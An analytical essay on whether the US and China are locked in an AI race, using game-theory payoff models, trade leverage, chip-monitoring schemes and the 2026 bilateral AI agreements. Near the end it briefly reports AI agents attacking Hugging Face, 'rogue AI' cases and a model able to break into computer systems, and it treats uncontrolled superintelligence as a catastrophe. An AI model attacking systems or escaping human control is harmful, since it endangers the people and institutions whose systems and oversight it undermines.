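*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states competing to build superintelligence each choose whether to race or hold back for safety. Four quantities determine the result.

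| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap ($\Delta$) | How far one state is ahead |
| Winner's advantage ($W$) | How much worse it is if the rival wins safely, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| Cost of losing control ($C$) | How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both, compared with a safe win worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty ($\sigma$) | How unpredictable the outcome is |

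Each state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, $1-W$ if its rival wins safely, and $-C$ if there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it held back.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, but a state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-W) = 1 - \tfrac{W}{2}$$

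If one races alone, it expects

$$0.9\,(0.85 - 0.15C) + 0.1\,(1-W)$$

When the winner takes everything ($W = 1$), each state's payoff is 0.5 if they hold back together, while a state that races alone gets $0.765 - 0.135C$. Racing alone is therefore better whenever $C$ is below about 1.96. Since losing has a payoff of 0 and winning has a payoff of 1, a state holds back only if the drop from defeat to catastrophe is at least about twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

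When $W$ is 0.3, holding back together has a payoff of 0.85, while racing alone has a payoff of $0.835 - 0.135C$. Racing alone is therefore never better, even if a catastrophe does no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

But a state may still race because it expects its rival to. If the rival races, racing gives the state a higher payoff than not racing, unless $C$ is above about 21.7 when $W$ is 1, or above 5.8 when $W$ is 0.3. The table gives one state's payoffs in three cases.

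| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W = 1$, $C = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| $W = 1$, $C = 4$ | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| $W = 0.3$, $C = 4$ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the other two are stag hunts. In the second row, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 49 percent likely to do the same. In the third row, the threshold is 5 percent. With a smaller advantage for the winner, two states need much less trust to avoid a race, though the danger of one remains.

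### Four possible situations

Roussel and his colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race, as in the first row. In Trust, either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, the potential catastrophe is so bad that each holds back whatever the other does.

In the fourth world, Subversion, which can arise when one state is far ahead, only the laggard races. Suppose $W$ is 1, $C$ is 3, and the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 32 percent, which makes the risk worthwhile. The leader still does better by holding back, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger.

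More uncertainty makes holding back more attractive. For equal states with a $W$ of 1, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers a lone racer's chance of winning from 82 to 68 percent. The $C$ at which a state stops wanting to race alone falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The paper describes $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one state always builds it, so $\sigma$ measures how much luck affects who wins.

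The model is of little use for judging a permanent ban, because when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence, but without any risk. The results support careful development by both states, on the assumption that enough care can make the technology completely safe.

### Why shared danger makes a race negative-sum

With a $W$ of 1, the two states' payoffs from any safe outcome add up to 1. Deciding who wins only divides that total, so this part of the contest is zero-sum, like a contest over market share. The risk of catastrophe lowers the total itself. If both hold back they expect 1 between them, and if both race they expect

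$$0.85 - 0.3C$$

This is 0.55 when $C$ is 1 and −0.35 when $C$ is 4. A state that races imposes half of the expected damage on its rival and ignores that half when it chooses.

A government that cares about relative gains will underrate the danger even more. If it subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own ($r = 0.5$), a catastrophe that hurts both equally counts half as much, while the difference between winning and losing counts one and a half times as much.

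In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds the same problem among companies. In his main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule governed how much computing power all three used for research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario, so the result is an illustration of how competition can multiply a risk, not a forecast.

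Rendall and his co-authors see two dangers in a race besides loss of control. The country that starts the race may lose it, and the race may lead to war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals might each expect to win a war, and one that feared permanent defeat might attack first. A race would also increase the pressure to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, because commanders would have less time to think.

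Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fear of attack could instead keep the peace. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country a strategic monopoly, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. In the first row of the payoff table, the payoff is 0.63 for racing alone and 0.50 for holding back together. If sabotage had a 30 percent chance of stopping the racer and leaving it with 0, the expected payoff from racing alone would fall to 0.44. But Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would work reliably, and striking a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat is supposed to prevent.

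Some people consider the danger a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety at the critical moment. The Subversion example partly supports him, since a leader that far ahead chooses to hold back. But his plan fails if the race stays close, and it requires a leader that wants to use its lead this way. Rendall and his co-authors see little sign that the Trump administration would.

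### What trade does to the winner's advantage

Trade affects the race mainly through $W$. With two equal states, a state wants to race alone only if $C$ is below $2.96W - 1$, so reducing $W$ by 0.1 lowers that threshold by about 0.3. If $W$ is below about 0.34, neither state wants to race alone.

$W$ falls when the loser can share in what the winner has made. If American superintelligence invented better medicines and batteries and China could buy them cheaply, losing the race would be less bad for China. Shared knowledge has a similar effect, because a country that soon learns how the winner's system works isn't behind for long. Gan's model of competing laboratories includes an extreme case in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, whereas real laboratories publish late and keep a lot secret. In that extreme case, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow down to the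 safer pace.

Access to the winner's products is worth much less to the loser if the winner can withdraw it. Suppose buying those products would give the loser 0.7, so $W$ is 0.3. If the winner can threaten to cut off access and demand concessions worth 0.5, the loser keeps only 0.2 and $W$ rises to 0.8. This applies Hirschman's point about dependence to a future in which one country sells something that nobody else can make. The United States gave other governments a small example in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models.

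American policy shows both effects. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest, and describes technology exports as a way to establish "global dominance". AI exports can make other countries both richer and more dependent. Whether they lower or raise China's estimate of $W$ depends on whether China thinks it could keep what it had bought. It would be more likely to keep a model that runs on Chinese computers than one it rents from an American company.

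$W$ also depends on the loser's own chokepoints. If an American superintelligence still depended on Chinese gallium and magnets, China would have something to bargain with, and $W$ would be lower. A government might therefore protect such industries as insurance against losing the AI race, as well as for their value in a trade dispute.

The credibility of a promise to share depends on the winner's reasons to keep it. Bill and Rose traded caps honestly because each wanted the other's next cap. A country that expects to need nothing from its partners after winning has no such reason, so an offer to share superintelligence later is least credible when $W$ is highest.

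### Whether automation will end dependence

A large part of international trade exists because labour is cheaper in some countries than in others. If AI and robots do the work, that reason for trade weakens. But countries would still have to import the minerals they lack, and automation may increase demand for them.

Suppose a country imports a component for $100, of which $60 pays for materials and $40 for foreign labour. Making it at home would require $160 of labour. If robots reduce the labour cost to $5 everywhere, the country can make the component itself for $65 and import only the materials. Its imports fall from $100 to $60 per component. But if the lower price doubles sales, it spends $120 on foreign materials for every $100 it used to spend on imported components.

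The country no longer depends on foreign workers, but it depends more on foreign mines and refineries. This resembles the current pattern in AI, where trade in AI goods is growing much faster than other trade. Economies of scale would also remain a reason to trade.

Later, AI could also reduce dependence on materials and equipment. It might find substitutes for rare earths, design chips that need less gallium, or help engineers work out how ASML's machines are built. Some of this needs only calculation and could happen quickly. Testing a new material in a factory takes longer, and opening a mine takes years, even with better planning. Interdependence may therefore grow for some time before it shrinks.

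The countries wouldn't all become independent at once. As with the chokepoints in today's truce, a country that expected to lose its bargaining power would have reason to use it early. The leader in AI would probably find substitutes first, which would raise $W$ just as the race was ending.

### Doubts about the risk

These models assume that governments believe in the danger. Roussel and his colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Heads of government may estimate the risk very differently.

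If a state thinks the risk from racing is only 1 percent, and nothing else changes, racing alone is better at a $W$ of 1 unless $C$ is above about 43. At a $W$ of 0.3, where racing alone was never better before, it is now better whenever $C$ is below about 12. Lowering the winner's advantage through trade therefore accomplishes much less if governments don't take the risk seriously.

Roussel and his colleagues think the perceived danger is growing. They point to a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and to the government safety institutes that followed. These responses show that governments have paid attention, but not that they would give up a lead. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that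 commits them to safety controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies work, as Gan notes.

Doubt about superintelligence can also prevent a race, because a government that considers it science fiction won't take great risks to build it first, even though it won't fear losing control of it. Rendall and his co-authors don't think China is obviously trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and they take the US decision to allow sales of H200 chips as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either. Like Arbel and Tokson, they worry that talk of a race could start one.

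Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation and more military contracts, although some of the people involved believe the threat is real. The game-theory models represent each country as a single player with one set of payoffs. But a company may gain from a race that harms its country, and a president may care more about the next election than about a catastrophe that would come after they leave office.

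Roussel and his colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. States choose only once, although a real race would give them many chances to change course. They can't choose a middle option, such as continuing with more safety work. The race ends when one state succeeds, although in reality the loser might carry on. If both eventually built superintelligence in a hurry, and each attempt had an independent 15 percent risk, the total risk would be about 28 percent.

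The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose $W$ is 0.3, $C$ is 3, and one government puts the risk at 15 percent while the other puts it at 1 percent. The sceptical government races regardless of what its rival does. The worried government would prefer that both hold back, but once its rival races, it does slightly better by racing too, so one sceptical government is enough to start a race.

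## Using trade ties to make and enforce AI rules

A government that doubts the dangers of advanced AI might still accept safety rules if refusing them meant losing chips or customers. Suppliers could sell only to countries that accept the rules, and inspectors could use sales records to check who is following them. Governments could also offer trade concessions in return for restraint, or stop trading with a country that cheats. All four methods get harder as the United States and China become less dependent on each other.

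### Selling only to countries that follow the rules

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system of such conditional access in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries that had adopted agreed safety standards and whose regulators enforced them. Those regulators would remain responsible for overseeing individual companies. Member countries would ban imports of goods that uncertified countries had made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

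The plan borrows from civil aviation, where a United Nations agency sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States judges foreign governments by the same standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, so Mexican airlines could keep their flights to American cities but couldn't add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023. Its airlines had no substitute for the American market, which gave the Mexican government a strong reason to comply.

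An AI scheme would need many members before it had that effect. Suppose there are ten equal countries, trade in AI goods with each partner is worth 5 to a country, and following the standards costs it 20. Members trade only with members, so outsiders can trade only with each other. If six of the other nine countries have joined, a seventh gets 30 − 20 = 10 by joining and 15 by staying out. If seven have joined, the next country gets 35 − 20 = 15 by joining and 10 by staying out. This is another stag hunt, so the scheme could succeed if nearly everyone expected it to, but with the United States and China on opposite sides it would probably split the world into two groups.

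The Montreal Protocol of 1987 passed this threshold. It restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer and banned trade in them with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. But companies were already developing substitutes for those chemicals, so compliance was fairly cheap. By contrast, a country that delays its best AI model may lose customers and military strength.

Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned gas, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it, so refusing to sell chips is easier to enforce than banning imports. Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their plan, which makes the plan easier for governments to accept but exempts some of the most dangerous uses. A certified country could import chips for civilian use and then run military systems on them.

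### Counting chips

Inspectors could use chip sales records to identify who might be able to break a rule. Nvidia sells most AI processors and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so a few companies know roughly how many exist and who first bought them. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how governments could use this information to verify compliance with limits on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of how each snapshot was produced. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect enough unregistered chips to avoid the system.

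Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips but has moved 5,000 of them to a secret data centre. Each chip that inspectors ask to see at random has a 95 percent chance of being where it should be. If they ask for 90, the chance that they find nothing wrong is

$$0.95^{90} \approx 0.01$$

So they would discover the problem 99 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the company can't bring the missing chips back before the visit and that every chip is on the register. Smuggled chips and chips from an uncooperative factory wouldn't be on it.

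Better algorithms are another problem for monitoring. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. If this continued, in less than five years a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 760, which is roughly the threshold in the American rule on remote access. Monitoring can therefore show who is able to build the most advanced systems, but it can only delay the spread of any particular ability.

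Buyers may also suspect that monitoring is a cover for spying. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited proposals by American lawmakers to make exported chips report their location. A registry run by both countries might be more acceptable than features that only Washington controls, but American officials would have to let Chinese inspectors see where American chips are.

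### Trading one concession for another

Governments can sometimes combine deals that would fail separately into one that both sides accept, which negotiators call issue linkage. For example, the United States could lower tariffs on Chinese goods in exchange for China accepting a rule on testing AI models.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| China accepts the testing rule | +5 | −3 |
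| The United States lowers tariffs | −2 | +4 |
| Both | +3 | +1 |

China would reject the first deal on its own and the United States would reject the second, but both gain from the package. Concern for relative gains can still prevent agreement. Under the earlier formula, $U = V - rR$, China values the package at $1 - 3r$, so it refuses if $r$ is above one third, unless the United States offers more.

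Climate policy offers an example of linking trade to another issue. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin promised to move faster towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Russia ratified it that November, which allowed the treaty to take effect. But Russia didn't join the WTO until 2012, and it later declined to take on a second round of Kyoto targets. The trade deal helped secure Russia's ratification but didn't give the country a lasting interest in cutting emissions.

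Linking trade to other issues can also prevent a deal, as it did when Congress tied the Soviet trade agreement to emigration. A government that sees its rival make concessions in return for restraint may threaten to do something dangerous so that it can win concessions for promising not to. Similarly, each side in the present truce can gain by introducing controls it is willing to trade away.

In a bargain over AI, what one side gives may also outlast what it gets in return. A country that receives 100,000 chips in exchange for adopting safety rules keeps the chips if it later drops the rules. The seller would be safer offering something it can withdraw, such as lower tariffs or rented computing power, or delivering the chips in small batches.

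### Punishing a breach

The threat of lost trade can hold an agreement together even though no court can enforce it. Suppose two countries agree to test their AI systems before release. If one skips the tests, it gains $g$ once, but the other then stops some trade, which costs the cheater $c$ in every later period. Let $d$ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. The lost trade costs it $c(d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots)$, so it complies if

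$$\frac{c\,d}{1-d} \geq g$$

If a government gains 30 by cheating, lost trade costs it 10 a year and $d$ is 0.8, the punishment comes to $10 \times 0.8 / 0.2 = 40$. This is more than the gain, so the government complies. The table gives the size of the punishment for other values. When $g$ is 30, the agreement holds wherever the punishment is at least 30.

| Yearly cost of lost trade (c) | d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 |
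|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 40 | 90 |
| 7.5 | 18 | 30 | 68 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Decoupling reduces $c$. With $d$ at 0.8, the agreement holds until trade has lost a quarter of its value, after which a government gains by cheating. The agreement can also fail before trade falls. If both governments expect trade to shrink by a quarter every year whatever they do, the punishment is worth only 15 today, because the cheater would soon have lost most of that trade anyway. Copeland makes the same point about trade expectations and war.

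One-sided decoupling lowers $c$, the cheater's loss, for only one country. If the United States replaced Chinese minerals while China still needed foreign chipmaking machines, China could no longer punish an American breach, but the United States could still punish a Chinese one. China would then have little reason to sign an agreement that in practice bound only China.

The punishment also depends on the other side noticing the breach. If it has only an even chance of finding out, the expected punishment falls from 40 to 20. If it finds out two years late, the punishment is worth about 26. In both cases the gain from cheating is larger than the punishment, so retaliation needs monitoring. It also needs a government willing to lose trade itself, and a president facing an election may prefer to overlook a small breach.

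The formula is least helpful for the most important rule, one whose violation could bring lasting dominance, because the gain from breaking it, $g$, might be far larger than any loss of trade. Trade retaliation is better suited to rules about testing, reporting and the sale of risky products, where cheating brings a modest advantage and both sides expect to keep trading.

### When controls are already in use

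If the United States would withhold its best chips from China anyway to stay ahead, China's access to them doesn't depend on whether it follows safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington could offer a better chip in return for stronger safety rules, but doing so would give up some of the lead that export controls are meant to protect.

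China may not want the reward much either. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, and Beijing has already shown it will accept slower progress for independence.

Chinese chipmaking also weakens later monitoring. Suppose foreign companies supply 80 percent of a country's AI chips, and inspectors can count only those imports. If controls lead the country to make 60 percent of its own chips, inspectors can count only the other 40 percent. They could count chipmaking machines instead, since China still buys most of these abroad, but this gives a much rougher estimate of chip output because chipmakers keep secret what share of their chips work. A factory that processes 5,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large chips on each, could make 3.6 million chips a year if every chip worked. If only 30 percent worked, it would make about 1.1 million.

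Rented computing power might be the best reward available, because the seller would keep its information about the customer and its power to punish. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such access for large projects. But officials decide on licences case by case, so they could in principle approve one for a Chinese company that accepted safety tests. The rule's stated purpose is to protect American security, and nothing suggests that the American government plans to use it this way.

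### Whether racing costs safety or buys it

Many advocates of AI safety rules think talk of a race with China makes them harder to pass. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He also called for removing barriers to American leadership. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. At the time of the September 2026 summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

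This shows that officials use the race as an argument against regulation, but not that the argument decides the outcome. Companies would oppose costly rules even without a foreign rival, and Trump favours deregulation in many industries with no Chinese competitor. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that America needed it to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. People who make this argument also tend to leave out that China regulates its own AI companies. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment, though these rules address political content at least as much as accidents.

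Others reply that a lead gives a country time to be careful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that export controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to understand what happens inside their models before building much more powerful ones. Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

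A lead over China doesn't by itself allow an American company to slow down, because its closest competitors are usually other American companies. Suppose one developer is a year ahead of every Chinese company but only a month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it pauses for six months, the country is still ahead, but the developer has fallen behind that rival. To use the lead for safety, the United States would need a rule that slowed all its leading developers together. The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's plan could work with domestic regulation, and it would probably fail if fear of China prevented that regulation.

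### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 that they needed to talk about AI and met in Geneva six months later, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

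Trump and Xi agreed to new government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). The official Chinese list from the September summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version has nearly the same wording but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Chinese text doesn't use the new term, although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

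Neither text limits what anyone may build. On the second day of Xi's visit, Trump had said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The results of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November are less clear, because the accounts differ.

| Account | What it reports on AI |
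|---|---|
| Chinese state media | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |
| Trump | He and Xi agreed to work out joint safety measures |
| Bessent | Humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes |
| A financial news site | The leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It appears neither in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor in the agency's fuller Chinese report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Both say that the governments will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. Yang and Wang add that Trump named "super intelligence", farm goods and energy as areas for more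 cooperation. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) carried Trump's remark about joint measures. "Minimum guardrails" therefore probably refers to something the leaders intend to negotiate, not rules they have adopted. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

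The evidence for the military understanding comes only from the American account, since neither Chinese report mentions it. Bessent described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding would also be very hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for a human command can look exactly like one that doesn't.

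### Making the incident channel work

The channel for AI incidents is the most concrete of these agreements, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by logogram, recommends a narrow, voluntary channel. It would cover dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals, and leave deliberate attacks by either government to other channels. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges, so that it worked when they needed it. The hardest cases would be incidents whose cause is still unknown. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Chinese specialist who warns that one country could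 mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A channel that excluded attacks might help little in the first hours of such an incident, so both sides would need to be able to say "this wasn't us" before they could prove it.

A China-US Focus article written after the earlier round of talks doubted the value of an AI hotline because past crisis channels between the two countries had problems. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may also stay silent about an AI accident if a report would embarrass it or reveal what its systems can do. Trade penalties wouldn't help much, since the other side can't punish a failure to report an accident it never learns about.

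The staffing is also difficult because it is unclear which agencies are responsible. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy over AI risks. China has a similar problem. The lack of a clear American lead may be why Bessent, whose department handles finance, has been the main American voice on the AI talks. He said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. That exchange would require engineers as well as trade negotiators.

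### The United Nations and China's alternative

The United Nations has brought more countries into the discussion, but it has little power. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and one by China, and each country supported the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

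The panel has no inspectors and can't issue orders. It could still matter if it persuades governments to agree on how dangerous AI is, because a single government that doubts the danger can start a race. The Trump administration is unlikely to give UN bodies more power. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI.

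China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters likely to be in Shanghai. China presents it as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries. Unlike the body Trager and colleagues had in mind, it would attract members with technology and training rather than the threat of being cut off from trade. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

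An organisation like this could eventually set safety standards for the models it helps to spread. But if China uses it mainly to win customers, strict standards would make China's offer less attractive. The US government has the same problem when it promotes American AI exports.

### How smaller states bargain

Competition between suppliers can weaken safety conditions by giving smaller countries a choice. Suppose American chips and services are worth 100 to a country and Chinese ones 60, and following a safety rule would reduce the value of either by 30. If only the United States requires the rule, the American offer is still worth 70, so the country accepts it. If Chinese products improve until they are worth 80, the country buys those instead, unless the United States drops the rule or pays the country to accept it. If both suppliers require the rule, the American offer is worth 70 and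 the Chinese one 50, and the country follows the rule whichever it chooses. The two powers could therefore compete for customers without weakening safety, but only if they agreed on the standard first.

The United Arab Emirates has bargained this way with some success. In 2024 the Emirati company G42, which was removing Chinese equipment from its systems, got a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in a deal that the American and Emirati governments backed. The following year the two governments announced plans for a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. The United States used conditional access much as Trager and colleagues describe, but its main conditions concerned China and the security of the technology rather than preventing accidents. A country will make only so many concessions, so an American demand to drop Huawei may use up influence that could have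 gone towards safety testing.

Malaysia has had to be more careful. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a project using 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips and withdrew the statement a day later. In July the government began requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips. Malaysia trades heavily with China and wanted to keep its supply of American chips, so it had good reason to avoid publicly offending either China or the United States.

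Countries that sell something scarce have more bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could ask for a say in safety rules in return for enforcing export controls, since a chip registry wouldn't work without TSMC's records or the memory makers' cooperation. So far they have mostly bargained over which sales they must give up. Some of them could raise safety as members of Pax Silica, but its declaration isn't binding, so it gives them little power to hold Washington to its commitments.

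### What brought the two governments together

The 2026 agreements came out of trade diplomacy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the September AI talks took place during trade consultations, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described them as preparation for a summit on both subjects. The truce also needed frequent renewal, which gave the two presidents a reason to meet three times in seven months. Without that reason to meet, they might have taken much longer to agree on an incident channel.

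However, there is little sign that either side made a trade concession to obtain an AI commitment. In November the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still discussed AI safety. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He had an interest in keeping the two separate, since linking them would have invited China to ask for chips in return, but the sequence of events supports his claim.

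Fear of accidents and misuse fits the content of the agreements better, since governments worried about such events would be likely to want an incident channel and a promise of human control. Before the May summit, an American official said that the two countries should open a channel on AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The article connects this with alarm over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a commentary from Tsinghua University cited the attack as a reason why communication had become more vital. The Center for American Progress (2026), an American think tank, wrote before the September talks that recent cases of rogue AI made their timing critical.

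Another explanation, which Asia Times attributes to Chinese state media and commentators, is that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. This flatters China, and the American lead in chips makes it unlikely to be the full explanation, but a country that believes its lead is shrinking has more reason to talk.

Shared fear was probably the main reason the two governments chose these subjects, while trade gave them the meetings and some of the goodwill. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks easier deals on farm goods can build trust for harder ones on technology. That may happen, but the AI commitments so far hardly test his idea, because neither government has given up any chips, models or development time.

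A better test of whether the AI dialogue depends on trade may come in January 2027. If the truce ends and the dialogue continues, as the arms talks did after the Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement, fear alone is probably enough to sustain it. If Beijing suspends the dialogue in response to new tariffs or chip controls, it did depend on trade, and a trade dispute could close the incident channel when the two governments trust each other least.
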